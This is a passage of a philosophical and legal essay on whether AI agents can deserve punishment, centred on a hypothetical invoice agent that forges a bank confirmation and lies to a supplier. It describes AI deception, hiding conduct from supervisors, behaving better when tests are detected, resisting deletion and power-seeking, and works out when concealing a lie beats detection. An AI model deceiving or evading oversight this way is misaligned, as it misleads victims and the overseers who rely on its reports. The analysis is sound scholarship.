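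To apply this test to the supplier's agent, suppose the developer deletes it and then discovers that a hacker forged the confirmation. The developer may regret losing a useful product, but most people wouldn't think it owed the agent an apology. They would be horrified if a human clerk had spent a year in prison for the same forgery.

Sparrow adds that an army would gain little from robots that could suffer in this way. Armies want robots so that they can fight without risking soldiers' lives, but using these robots would endanger other beings that matter morally.

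In his article in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley rejects both parts of Sparrow's argument. He thinks engineers could build robots that respond to moral criticism but feel no pain, so armies could deploy the robots without wronging them. Such a robot would have what he calls "machine guilt". It would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would cause it to revise how it evaluated possible actions. Cogley thinks such a robot would deserve blame for wrongs within the area it was trained for.

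He concedes that punishment by definition involves harm, so a robot that can't be harmed can't strictly be punished. People could still disable or destroy it in a way that expressed condemnation, which he calls "punishment*". If people want punishment to hurt because the pain of guilt teaches offenders to behave better, he argues, a robot that can learn without pain provides the same benefit with less moral harm. If they simply enjoy hurting wrongdoers, he thinks the desire itself is at fault.

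Cogley's reply leaves out desert, which is the retributivist's reason for punishing. To a retributivist, disabling a robot that can't be harmed isn't real punishment. The reply works better for people who justify punishment by its effects, but they need punishment less than he suggests. Destroying a robot teaches it nothing, because it can no longer revise anything. Cogley also asks why designers shouldn't build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong, and he accepts that designers might.

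His robots also differ from the supplier's agent. He imagines specialized machines whose builders avoid pain by leaving out the mechanisms that produce it in animals, such as receptors for extreme heat. A language model has no such receptors, which is some reason to think it feels no pain. But its developers didn't choose its capacities one at a time, and they can't be sure it is unable to suffer. Schwitzgebel's doubts about machine consciousness fully apply to it.

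A retributivist who wants to punish the agent faces a dilemma. If nothing can harm the agent, punishing it can't give a wrongdoer the suffering it deserves. If something can harm it, the agent has a claim not to be harmed without good reason, and the case that it deserves harm is weak. Dogs and babies can suffer, but that doesn't make them deserve to. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that deletion would make the agent suffer and, if so, a 10% chance that the agent deserves it. For that person, deletion has a 3% chance of causing deserved suffering and a 27% chance of causing undeserved suffering.

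The developer might still be right to delete the agent to protect other suppliers, but someone who deletes it for that reason will want to avoid causing any suffering. A retributivist wants the agent to suffer, which makes retribution cruel as well as risky when it is doubtful that the agent deserves it.

There may also be reasons not to treat an AI system harshly even if it feels nothing. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment in which people hesitated to switch off a robot only when it objected and said it was afraid of the dark. They also discuss the worry that cruelty toward machines could encourage cruelty toward people or animals. Such effects would be a reason to keep sanctions humane, but they can't show that harsh treatment wrongs the system itself.

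### Deterring a system that weighs outcomes

Punishment can deter an agent that doesn't deserve it, and perhaps even one that can't suffer. An agent that chooses whatever best serves its own goals on average won't lie if the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction is greater than what it gains from lying. Suppose a lie is worth 10 to the agent, whether or not anyone discovers it, and that by giving up 2 of that value the agent can hide the lie better and reduce the chance of detection from 5% to 1%.

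| Sanction | Does the agent hide the lie? | Chance of detection | Average sanction | Average result of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 5% | 5 | +5 |
| 300 | No | 5% | 15 | −5 |
| 300 | Yes, at a cost of 2 | 1% | 3 | +5 |
| 100 | Yes, at a cost of 2 | 1% | 1 | +7 |

With a sanction of 100, the agent expects to gain by lying. If the sanction is tripled, the agent expects to lose by telling an unconcealed lie, but it still expects to gain if it conceals the lie. Deterring the concealed lie by severity alone would require a sanction of more than 800.

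Severe sanctions also make concealment more attractive. Cutting the chance of detection by four percentage points reduces the agent's average loss from sanctions by 4 when the sanction is 100 and by 12 when it is 300, while the agent loses 2 by concealing the lie in either case. Better detection doesn't have this drawback. If an audit caught even 4% of the concealed lies, the agent would lose an average of 12 to a sanction of 300 and another 2 to concealment. With a total loss of 14, it would no longer gain by lying.

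The same arithmetic applies to a calculating human fraudster, but it is safer to assume that a human minds the sanction. The 300 in the table measures how bad the sanction is for the agent's goals, not how harsh it looks to the public. If the agent only wants to close the supplier's query today, deletion next month doesn't affect that goal, so even a 100% chance of detection wouldn't deter it. Lemley and Casey similarly say that robots will be deterred only if their algorithms count sanctions as a loss. The law relies on most people not wanting to go to jail, and on human tendencies such as risk aversion. Machines may not share any of these.

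The example also assumes that the agent believes the threat and has a fair idea of the odds. Peter Asaro, whom Abbott and Sarch quote, adds that punishing others can't deter an agent unless it recognizes that its own choices resemble theirs. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch thought that the AI systems of the time wouldn't respond to punishment. A current language model can read that a company withdrew another model for forging receipts and infer that the same could happen to it, but that prospect may not matter to it.

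Developers could try to make an agent care about being deleted, but this would be an odd way to prevent lying. If they could reliably give it an aversion to deletion worth 300, they could presumably give it an aversion to lying worth 11. That would outweigh the gain of 10 from lying without anyone having to catch the agent. Abbott and Sarch likewise suspect that programming AI systems to obey the law from the start would work better than programming them to respond to convictions.

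An agent that strongly wanted to avoid deletion could also be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to hide any mistake that might get it deleted, including honest ones, and perhaps to resist its developers. If the aversion deterred the agent only because the agent felt it, developers would have given it the capacity to suffer so that they could threaten it. Ungless and colleagues also raise this problem.

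### Deciding what to punish

A human forger's body, memories and character normally stay together, so imprisoning the body also confines the rest. Ungless and colleagues ask what would count as "the accused" when an AI system is distributed across machines or exists in several versions. There are at least four candidates in the case of the supplier's agent.

The conversation is the single run of text in which the agent planned and produced the forgery. It is closest to the crime, because the plan may exist nowhere else. But it will probably have ended before anyone discovers the forgery, so a court would have to restart it to punish it.

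A running copy is the program that was operating on a server at the time. It may have been serving several customers at once, and different machines may have handled successive steps of the same conversation. Shutting one copy down would interrupt other customers' work, and the agent would be available from another machine moments later.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and every copy of the model shares them. They outlast the conversation and helped to produce the lie, so they are a natural target for deletion. But a thousand other firms may be using the same weights to pay invoices honestly, and deletion would take away their agents too. Abbott and Sarch call this kind of harm to innocent people "spillover". They reply that prison also harms prisoners' children, and that courts could order narrower remedies, such as reprogramming. The comparison with prison helps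 only if the weights are the offender, which isn't obvious, because they would not have produced this forgery without this firm's instructions, records and tools.

A trained character is a lasting pattern in how the model behaves, such as a readiness to cover up its failures. It is the closest thing to what people resent in a liar. Developers can change it without deleting the weights, and it might reappear in a later model with different weights. But if retraining removes the pattern, the character that the court condemned no longer exists. A reformed human forger can look back on the forgery with shame and accept that the sentence was deserved, whereas the retrained model may have no memory of the deception.

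Copying makes the choice harder still. Suppose investigators save the agent's conversation just after the forgery and restart it on ten machines. All ten copies have a record of forging the confirmation. If the agent deserved a year out of service, it is unclear whether each copy should serve a year or one could serve it for all ten. If investigators instead restart the conversation from just before the forgery, the resulting copy has the same weights and character but hasn't forged anything.

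The right target of punishment depends on its purpose. Retributivists need to punish whatever did wrong, which may be a conversation that no longer exists. A court that wants to deter the agent has to threaten something the agent cares about, which might be the survival of its weights or only the completion of its task. Protecting other suppliers requires changing whatever would lie again. A single sanction can serve all three purposes when the forger is human, but perhaps not when it is an AI system.

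### The legal debate

Abbott and Sarch describe the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy as perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI. Hallevy argues that any entity can be criminally liable if it meets all the requirements of an offence, both the external act and the internal mental state. Courts already convict corporations, and he sees no substantive legal difference between corporations and AI. He also adapts human sentences to AI, with deletion replacing capital punishment, and says an AI system can do community service by working for the public good. According to Ungless and colleagues, critics have called these proposals poorly thought out.

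Abbott and Sarch show how a court might find that a machine had the required mental state without deciding whether it is conscious. The mental state seems the hardest requirement for a machine to meet. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which people who intend an outcome look for ways to make it more likely and adjust what they are doing when it isn't working. A court could ask whether the supplier's agent would have improved its forged confirmation if the supplier had doubted it. It could also judge knowledge on similar evidence, such as whether the agent relied on a piece of information in its plans and revised them when that information turned out to be false.

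On the theory Abbott and Sarch use, criminal culpability means showing insufficient regard for legally protected interests. This resembles Strawson's ill will, but they say legal culpability can differ from moral blameworthiness. Courts look mainly at what someone's conduct displays and don't search far into private motives. If Abbott and Sarch are right, a court could coherently convict an agent that nobody could fittingly resent, so their argument doesn't help show that the supplier's resentment is fitting.

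Abbott and Sarch begin with a real case from 2015, when Swiss police seized an artwork called Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online market and had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The program's human creators were easy to find, but Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. In one of their examples, a program that buys class materials for students learns from their online discussions to order radioactive material and causes several deaths, even though everyone involved took reasonable care. The forged confirmation is a less dramatic case of the same kind.

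In such cases, they see two main benefits of punishing the AI system. Destroying it would cost its owners and developers money, which would give them and others a reason to be more careful. A conviction would also publicly affirm that the victim's rights matter. But the threat of a fine would give owners the same reason to be careful, and a developer that has already taken reasonable precautions may not know what else to do.

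Abbott and Sarch think punishing AI systems would have considerable drawbacks. Courts would need expert evidence about how each system works, and AI systems would need some kind of legal personality before anyone could charge them. This status might consist only of duties at first, but they fear "rights creep", pointing to the rights that American corporations have gradually acquired. State punishment could also encourage people to think of AI systems as more human than they are, and so to trust them too much. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is theoretically coherent but unjustified, because less disruptive measures could achieve nearly as much.

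They would prefer to make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier by default. Otherwise it would be the owner, the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify a developer. The law would give this person duties of supervision and care, and breaching them negligently or recklessly would be a crime. The Responsible Person would be punished for their own failure rather than for what the machine did.

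In the supplier case, the Responsible Person would be the agent's developer, which had tested for deception with reasonable care. A court would acquit the developer unless the new duties required more than that. Naming in advance who must take care should make some harms less likely and some failures easier to prosecute, but it can't guarantee that somebody will deserve punishment after every harm. Abbott and Sarch could close that gap by making the Responsible Person criminally liable without fault, but they have serious reservations about punishing the blameless and aren't convinced that Hard AI Crime is a big enough problem to justify it.

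Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personality for AI in 2017. According to Ungless and colleagues, the three think the disadvantages outweigh the benefits, because companies could pass responsibility to an AI system whose punishment would serve no purpose. Suppose the firm had registered its invoice agent as a legal person with $500 in its account. The supplier might win its case against the agent but recover only $500 of the $40,000 it lost. This objection also weakens the case for deterrence, since owners who can pass their liability to a machine have less reason to be careful with it.

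The most direct argument for punishing the machine is that doing so could satisfy its victims. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, imagines a society in which generous charities immediately compensate anyone hit by a car. The victims lose no money, but they might still be frustrated that the drivers walk away. Mulligan thinks they want satisfaction, which involves restoring their standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Revenge is one way to get it. People harmed by a robot may need to take revenge on the robot itself, Mulligan argues, because they can't always choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone else.

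The psychological research Mulligan cites gives this argument only limited support. One study found that revenge satisfies people when the target understands that the suffering is a response to what they did. Another found that punishing someone can keep people thinking about a wrong they might otherwise have forgotten. If the supplier's agent says it understands why it is being deleted, the statement may mean as little as its apology did. Abbott and Sarch also compare punishing machines to please their victims with giving in to a mob. The comparison is weaker if the machine can't be wronged, but they are right that popularity alone doesn't justify a practice.

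Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does and what the public expects, and surveys find that some people want to punish AI systems. But Mulligan points out that victims can also get satisfaction from an apology or a court's public judgment, and that some plaintiffs want only symbolic damages. Such remedies suit victims of deception particularly well. A court could publicly find that the supplier had relied on a forged confirmation, which would help restore the supplier's reputation without convicting the agent.

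Lemley and Casey consider the problem through the law of remedies, which determines what someone gets after winning a case. They suggest that the law might put less emphasis on moral guilt when robots cause harm, and compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. Court orders are harder to use, they argue, because robots can't directly obey orders that aren't written in computer code. This is less true now that AI agents follow instructions in English. GPT-6 Astra, for example, attacked outside projects far less often when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A court could order the firm to give its agent clear rules about payment confirmations and to check whether it follows them.

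If that didn't work, Lemley and Casey think the law might need a "robot death penalty", and they note that companies have already taken some misbehaving robots offline permanently. They call this a sort of specific deterrence, which means discouraging an offender from reoffending. It is closer to incapacitation, because deleting a system stops it from acting at all. A court could order deletion for the same reason that a regulator recalls a car with faulty brakes, without deciding whether the system deserved it.

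## Danaher's argument for a retribution gap

A court can order the deletion of an AI agent that lied, but this may not satisfy people who think somebody deserves to suffer for the lie. Danaher predicts that this dissatisfaction will become more common as machines take over human work. His argument concerns machines with a lot of what Thomas Hellström calls autonomous power, which depends on how much a machine can do, and in how many settings, without human control. A self-driving car has much more of it than a landmine, which can do nothing except explode when something presses on it. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground has none, so if it kills the wrong person, people can blame the pilot.

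The argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone to blame and punish, either the agent itself or someone responsible for it. Many moral and legal philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more of these outcomes.
3. People will therefore want to blame and punish robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
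4. But neither the robots nor the people behind them will be appropriate targets of retributive blame.
5. If people look for appropriate targets and there are none, there is a retribution gap.
6. The growing use of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

Danaher claims only that it will be harder to blame robots and their makers appropriately as robots become more autonomous, not that they will never deserve blame. Unlike Sparrow, who wanted armies to give up autonomous weapons, he isn't arguing against building robots.

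### The evidence that people want retribution

Part of the evidence is that people tend to see agents where there are none. Some psychologists think the human brain has a hyperactive system for detecting agency, which responds to anything that seems to move by itself, and they have used this theory to explain belief in spirits. Danaher doesn't rely heavily on the theory, but thinks this tendency makes people more likely to see harm from a robot as something an agent did. People could easily see an AI system that plans its replies to a supplier as an agent even without this tendency.

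People also like to punish. Anthropologists find punishment and blame in all human societies, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Punishing seems to activate parts of the brain's reward circuit, so it probably feels good. This evidence doesn't show that people want retribution, because they might be punishing to prevent further violations.

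Danaher therefore also draws on the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who concluded in a 2008 review that people are natural retributivists. Danaher's summary of their review, *Are we innate retributivists* (2014), describes several of the experiments. In one, participants knew only that a crime had taken place and could choose what to learn about it. On their first choice, 97% asked for information relevant to retribution, and most did so again on their second and third. In another, participants sentenced offenders in ten cases ranging from petty theft to assassination. They based their sentences on the seriousness of the crime and largely ignored how likely the offender was to reoffend. In a third, participants would accept a court that repaired harm without punishing the offender for "Halloween mischief" but not for attempted murder.

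Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish*, separated desert from deterrence by varying the facts relevant to each. In one experiment, 329 Princeton students read about a man who had either embezzled money to help his company's underpaid foreign workers or dumped toxic waste for profit. The crime was either easy to detect and unlikely to get much publicity, or hard to detect and likely to get a lot of it. Someone who wants to deter crime should give a longer sentence in the second situation, because potential offenders are less afraid of being caught and more of them will hear about the sentence. On average, the students gave the embezzler three or four weeks in jail and the dumper a year, but detection and publicity made no difference.

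In a further experiment, the students wanted a company to put more resources into preventing future embezzlement than into catching the embezzler. They assigned more to prevention when the embezzler's motive was worse, but not when the crime was harder to detect. So they endorsed deterrence as a goal while responding mainly to how wrong the crime was.

In the 2014 summary, Danaher raises two doubts about this research. The first is that Carlsmith and Darley assume retribution and good consequences are rival aims, although some philosophers think a concern for consequences can include a concern for proportion. The second is that most participants seem to have been American students. Rehren and Zisman, in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, weaken the second doubt with a study of British adults, who chose five pieces of information to help them sentence an offender. Their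 first choice scored five points, their second four, and so on. In the group with no special instructions, information about retribution averaged 9.2 points, information about keeping a dangerous offender off the streets 5.6, and information about deterrence only 0.3. Some deterrence items may have scored badly because their relevance to a sentence was less obvious.

Carlsmith and Darley suggested that retribution is a quick intuition, which people occasionally override by thinking harder. If so, people might want less retribution after some reflection. When Rehren and Zisman asked a second group to think carefully, its choices were much the same. But this group spent only about four seconds longer on each choice, so the study was a weak test of reflection's effect.

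A more important limitation for Danaher's argument is that somebody was guilty in all of these experiments. They show how people sentence a wrongdoer, but not that people keep looking for one after learning that nobody was at fault. People who give shorter sentences for better motives are responding to blameworthiness, so they might stop wanting punishment if nobody is blameworthy.

However, Carlsmith and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Mark Alicke suggesting that people don't judge fault impartially. His participants blamed a car accident on the driver, rather than on other plausible causes such as an oil slick, when the driver was on an immoral errand but not when the errand was moral. People who already dislike AI companies might similarly find fault with a careful developer. Researchers have since tested directly whom people blame when an AI system causes harm.

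Danaher admits that his argument involves an "awkward dance" between psychology and ethics. The first step says that people want wrongdoers punished and that many philosophers approve, but not that those philosophers are right. Their approval matters because the wish for punishment could simply be a bias that people should try to overcome. If wrongdoers do deserve to suffer, the wish is usually a response to something important, even when no one is a proper target for it.

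### Why neither the machine nor its makers may deserve blame

It is easier to accept that robots will cause more harm as people use them more. In July 2015 the *Financial Times* reported that a robot had killed a worker at a car plant in Germany, and some people called it the first robot homicide. Better design won't necessarily reverse the trend. If an AI agent makes a tenth as many serious errors per invoice as a clerk but handles a hundred times as many invoices, it will make ten times as many serious errors. Danaher adds that moral rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and that a machine that learns such rules from examples may learn the wrong ones. Some people will also build machines to do wrong, though then there is somebody to blame.

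Danaher gives several reasons to doubt that machines can deserve blame. To meet his standard of culpability, a machine would need something like knowledge or intentions, and some philosophers have long denied that running a program could give it real ones. The AI systems of 2016 also tended to work best when they didn't imitate human minds. Chess programs and face-recognition systems relied on patterns in huge amounts of data and needed nothing that worked like a belief or an intention. Even a machine with beliefs and intentions might be insensitive to moral reasons. Cogley, writing in The Gradient, disagrees with Danaher about future machines.

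Danaher also compares robots to corporations. He says that after the 2008 financial crisis, people wanted individual bankers to suffer, and fining the banks didn't satisfy them. This is evidence about what people find satisfying, but it doesn't show whether a bank or a machine can deserve punishment. Still, it suggests a problem for extending corporate criminal responsibility to harm caused by AI devices, an option that Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) mention in their introduction to a volume on robots and criminal law. If Danaher is right about the banks, many victims would still be unsatisfied after a court convicted the company.

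Blaming the makers can fail in two ways. Sometimes their connection to the wrong is too weak, because the machine learned to act in ways they neither intended nor expected. In other cases the connection is strong enough, but the blame each person deserves seems too small for the harm.

Suppose a clerk who forged the supplier's bank confirmation would merit 100 units of blame. An AI agent forged it instead, and ten engineers had each been slightly careless in testing the agent's honesty, which merits 2 units each. Together the engineers account for 20 units, and the other 80 are unassigned. A court that wanted to divide all 100 equally among the engineers would have to assign each of them 10 units, five times what they deserve. Danaher's standard leaves an even larger gap, because he doesn't think ordinary carelessness merits retributive blame at all.

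Blame does not really add up this way. Two clerks who plan a forgery together may each deserve as much blame as a clerk who did it alone, so there is no fixed total to divide. Adding people doesn't fill the gap either. If fifty careless engineers each deserved 2 units of blame, the total would be 100, but all of it would be for poor testing, and the supplier still wouldn't have found anyone who deserved blame for lying to it.

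One could argue that releasing any highly autonomous machine is reckless, which would make the engineers more culpable. Danaher replies that people don't judge the makers of other useful devices this way when someone misuses them, and that this standard would be unfair to engineers who couldn't reasonably have expected what the machine did.

### What changes when the machine deceives

The supplier's agent is more likely to have something like intentions than the chess programs Danaher had in mind, because it planned its forgery around what the supplier would believe. It might well pass the test for intention that Abbott and Sarch borrow from Bratman.

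This weakens only one of Danaher's doubts. An agent can plan a lie without being conscious or understanding why the supplier is entitled to the truth. The case against blaming machines now has to depend more on their lack of consciousness and moral understanding, and less on the claim that they have nothing like intentions.

Deception also changes the case for blaming developers, because they and government researchers now publish how often AI models deceive in tests. Suppose a developer knows that its agent gives a false report on about one task in 10,000, and its customers give the agent ten million tasks a month. The developer should expect about a thousand false reports a month, even though it can't predict any particular one.

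That may be enough knowledge for recklessness, as with the driver who knows the brakes are worn. But recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustified, and releasing the agent might be reasonable if it misreports less often than human clerks and someone checks its work. Letting the agent confirm payments unchecked would be harder to defend.

Some harms that would have looked like gaps in 2016 may therefore now be cases of recklessness or gross negligence. The supplier case isn't one of them as long as the developer and the firm took reasonable care. They may even have an excuse that makers of other faulty products don't have, because an AI system that behaves better when it detects a test can mislead its developer before it misleads anyone else. But a developer that knows this can happen shouldn't put too much trust in a good test result.

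Deception probably also makes people want more punishment. People resent lies more than mistakes, and in the experiments by Carlsmith and colleagues, people who felt more moral outrage gave harsher sentences. If the developer was careful, the forgery increases the wish for punishment without making anyone more deserving of it.

### Blaming the machine anyway

In the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty's car breaks down, and he shouts at it and thrashes it with a branch. If people treat robots the same way, they will have a target for their retribution and the gap will seem to disappear.

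Danaher takes this possibility seriously. Kim and Hinds found in 2006 that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, but less responsible when it explained what it was doing. An earlier study by Hinds and others found that people held less human-looking robots less responsible. Danaher thinks neither explanations nor looks should affect blame, because blame should depend on whether the robot had the right capacities and used them. He also points out that manufacturers have little reason to make a car or a military drone look human.

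The second point is less reassuring now that many AI systems work in language. An invoice agent has no face, but its emails can sound just like a clerk's. The effect of explanations is also harder to dismiss when the machine deceives. If a robot can do wrong at all, hiding what it is doing may be worse than explaining it. So blaming the agent more for its secrecy is not the same mistake as blaming a robot more for having a face.

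Danaher's main reply is that even if people found it easy and satisfying to blame a machine, they would only have tricked themselves into thinking it deserved blame. The scene in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his car is funny partly because viewers can see that the car doesn't deserve it. Companies might also encourage people to blame machines, because this could protect a manufacturer that deserves the blame.

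### People and machines acting together

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that philosophers worry too much about gaps because they treat machines as more independent than they are. An automated car pursues goals and obeys traffic rules, but people set those goals, watch how it performs, and can stop or update it. Unlike a responsible adult, the car can't defend its conduct against criticism.

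Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and makes sure she does it properly, the two are acting together, even if she does most of the work. Responsibility falls on whoever is able to take it. In Nyholm's example of a bank robbery, a child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult who started and supervises the robbery is responsible.

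On this view, people should ask which humans are most responsible for what a machine does. Nyholm suggests looking at who supervises it, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works, as well as at ownership and people's roles. He applies this to cases modelled on two crashes in 2016. Google accepted some responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus. Tesla expressed sympathy after a customer died in a car on autopilot, but said the customer is "always in control and responsible." Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold the person in the car responsible if they are supervising the driving and would take over when necessary. If a company monitors and updates the car, the engineers look more responsible.

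Danaher also denies that unpredictability alone removes responsibility. People who knowingly use dangerous and unpredictable equipment can be responsible for the harm it does. This supports the argument that published findings about AI deception can make a careless developer culpable.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, agrees that automated cars don't act independently of people, but doesn't think this closes the gap. Nyholm's questions can have different people as answers. A passenger might tell a car to go to the grocery store, while the manufacturer's software chooses the route. Each is acting with the car but not with the other, and if it crashes, it isn't clear which of them to blame. Nyholm acknowledges that such cases are difficult and doesn't try to settle them.

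De Jong doubts that blaming everyone involved a little will add up to the right total, even when investigators have identified them all. This objection is weaker if blame has no fixed total. De Jong's better point is that Nyholm looks for the people responsible for a machine, while Danaher looks for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. In the supplier case, the firm gave the agent its task and could have stopped it, and the developer understood the agent best. Both may be responsible for the agent in Nyholm's sense without deserving punishment for forgery.

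Deception creates another problem for Nyholm. Suppose the child breaks a neighbor's window with the rake, hides the glass, and tells both her parent and the neighbor that a bird did it. Although she and her parent raked the leaves together, she lied alone. The parent may have to pay for the window without deserving blame for the lie.

An agent that hides its conduct from its supervisors is not deferring to them, at least in that respect. Nyholm grants that real gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots and could no longer regard them as collaborators. The supplier's agent falls between that case and an ordinary automated car. The firm could have switched the agent off at any time, but did not know it had a reason to because the agent hid its conduct.

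### Holding commanders responsible

Hellström suggests treating the makers of autonomous machines like military commanders, who can be responsible for what their troops do. If a company released an autonomous robot, its senior managers would answer for the robot's misdeeds. Danaher thinks announcing such a rule in advance would give managers a reason to be careful, for example by building in a way to shut the robot down. It would also make them fairer targets of blame, because they would have known the rule when they entered the business.

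Danaher's main worry is that courts applying command responsibility can punish people who don't deserve it. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for war crimes that his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly didn't know what his troops were doing. The verdict was controversial, and later versions of the doctrine were less strict.

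The same choice of standards arises for robot makers. A strict rule would punish managers who knew nothing about a forgery and could not have prevented it. A more relaxed rule that required them to have known or been at fault would acquit careful managers and leave the gap open. Danaher quotes Sparrow's warning that officers who order the use of autonomous weapons would sometimes be entirely responsible for actions they could not control.

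Advance warning makes a strict rule fairer, but it doesn't make anyone culpable. If a woman guarantees her brother's loan and he stops paying, she owes the money because she agreed to repay it if he didn't, but she doesn't deserve blame for his default. De Jong mentions that Volvo, Google and Mercedes have said they would accept full responsibility for collisions caused by their autonomous cars. Such a promise helps decide who pays the victims. But if an executive promised to go to prison whenever the company's agent forged a document, that promise wouldn't show that the executive deserved prison.

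Armies also differ from AI companies in a way Danaher doesn't discuss, because soldiers who commit war crimes can deserve punishment themselves. Command responsibility therefore normally adds a second wrongdoer to the first. If a machine can't deserve punishment, its commander is the only possible target, which increases the pressure to find the commander guilty.

Danaher also worries that a strict rule could delay machines that would save lives, such as safer self-driving cars, and that it would be hard to apply to robots developed by people scattered across several countries with no clear hierarchy. The second concern matters little when a large company sells the AI agent, but more when strangers have each modified a freely available model with no one in charge.

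### Whether anyone's punishment is missing

A committed retributivist might deny that there is a gap. Retributivism requires punishment only when someone deserves it, so if nobody does, no punishment is missing. Suppose an avalanche kills a climber even though everyone responsible for the route took proper care. The climber's family may badly want someone to suffer for the death, but retributive justice doesn't require it.

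Danaher accepts that a retributivist doesn't have to fill the gap by finding someone to punish, because the gap he describes is between what people want and what anyone deserves. But retributivists still have reason to worry about it, because people who can't find anyone guilty may punish someone innocent. This is a good reply, though it means that the term "retribution gap" can mislead, since the danger is that people will punish too much, not too little.

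### Three predicted consequences

Danaher expects scapegoating to be one result. Companies could steer blame toward their machines, while courts or the public could stretch concepts like gross negligence to blame programmers who had done nothing seriously wrong. Alicke's car experiments suggest that this could happen unintentionally, since people may decide that the least sympathetic candidate caused the harm. A deceptive agent could make scapegoating worse. If the supplier's agent had altered its records to make it look as if a clerk had approved the forged confirmation, the clerk might have been fired before anyone checked.

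People might also lose trust in the law. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and others argue that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about what is wrong and how severely to punish it. If courts repeatedly find nobody guilty, victims may stop trusting them and perhaps take justice into their own hands. *The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010) makes the related argument that doing justice may be the most effective way to control crime.

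This doesn't give courts a reason to convict a blameless engineer, since people who understood the case would find that unjust too. Carlsmith and colleagues cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people's willingness to obey the law depends most on whether they think its procedures are fair. If so, the supplier might keep trusting a court that investigated the forgery thoroughly and explained why nobody was guilty, but it would have much less reason to trust one that never investigated.

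The third consequence is an opportunity for people who oppose retribution. Robinson's critics think intuitions about punishment depend on culture and can change. If they are right, a series of serious harms without culprits could unsettle people's belief in retribution. Danaher thinks people who want the criminal law to focus on reducing harm might then be taken more seriously.

This prediction is in tension with the one about trust in the law. The more fixed people's intuitions are, the more trust courts could lose, but the less chance critics of retribution have of changing anyone's mind. Both predictions could still come true if people are angry at first and adjust later, or if some people adjust and others don't.

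Giving up retribution might not make people more lenient either. When Carlsmith and colleagues asked some of their students to sentence the embezzler or the toxic-waste dumper again, this time to deter crime, the average severity rose from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The students raised their sentences whether or not the crime was hard to detect. Retributivism at least forbids punishing people more than they deserve. Without that limit, a public that wanted to deter AI companies from releasing deceptive agents might support harsh sentences even for developers who had been careful.

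## Whom people blame, and where the blame goes when the AI system cannot bear it

Danaher's evidence that people want retribution came from experiments in which somebody was guilty. Researchers have since run experiments in which an AI system does the damage, and participants decide how much to blame the system, its user and the company that built it. Their answers can show whether people try to blame the machine, and who gets the blame when a court won't allow that, but not who deserves blame.

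### Dividing blame between an AI system and its user

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a short story in which a man named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides that the best way is to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Fifty people rated Brown and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100. On average they gave the AI 78.4 for blame and Brown 45. They also thought the AI did more to cause the losses and was better able to foresee them.

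The AI acts last in this story, and people often put more weight on the last step before a harm, so Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the crime. When Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 47.4 and Brown 86.7, even though the AI did the hacking. A separate group that read about the harmless request gave the AI 73.7 and Brown 49.7. Participants seem to have cared more about who chose to rob the bank than about who carried out the robbery, roughly as Strawson would expect of people looking for ill will.

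In another version, Brown tells the AI that he has ideas for political projects and wants to raise money for a campaign, but he doesn't ask it to do anything. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, and robs the bank. Brown's average blame rating was 49.4, almost the same as when he had asked the AI to make money, though he did nothing obvious to deserve it. The ratings varied widely, and some participants may have suspected him of dropping a hint, or picked the middle of the scale because they weren't sure. Still, participants may have blamed Brown partly because he was the only human suspect.

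Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. The table uses both studies to compare the blame a human and an AI received for the same role in the crime.

| Part in the crime | Average blame for a human | Average blame for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
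| Only asked the other to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked to make money and chose to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the AI less than the human in every role, by 20 to 40 points. The difference was largest when the role was following orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free than a person to refuse an order to rob a bank. But they also cite earlier studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

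Philosophers who think AI systems are exempt from blame would presumably give the AI a zero, far below 74. But "blame" on a rating scale needn't mean resentment, since people also blame ice for car crashes. Ungless and colleagues mention some evidence that people mean more than this when they judge machines. In a study by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, participants agreed that a robot literally, not just metaphorically, knew its action would cause harm. If people believe that about a robot, their complaint against it is different from blaming ice for a crash.

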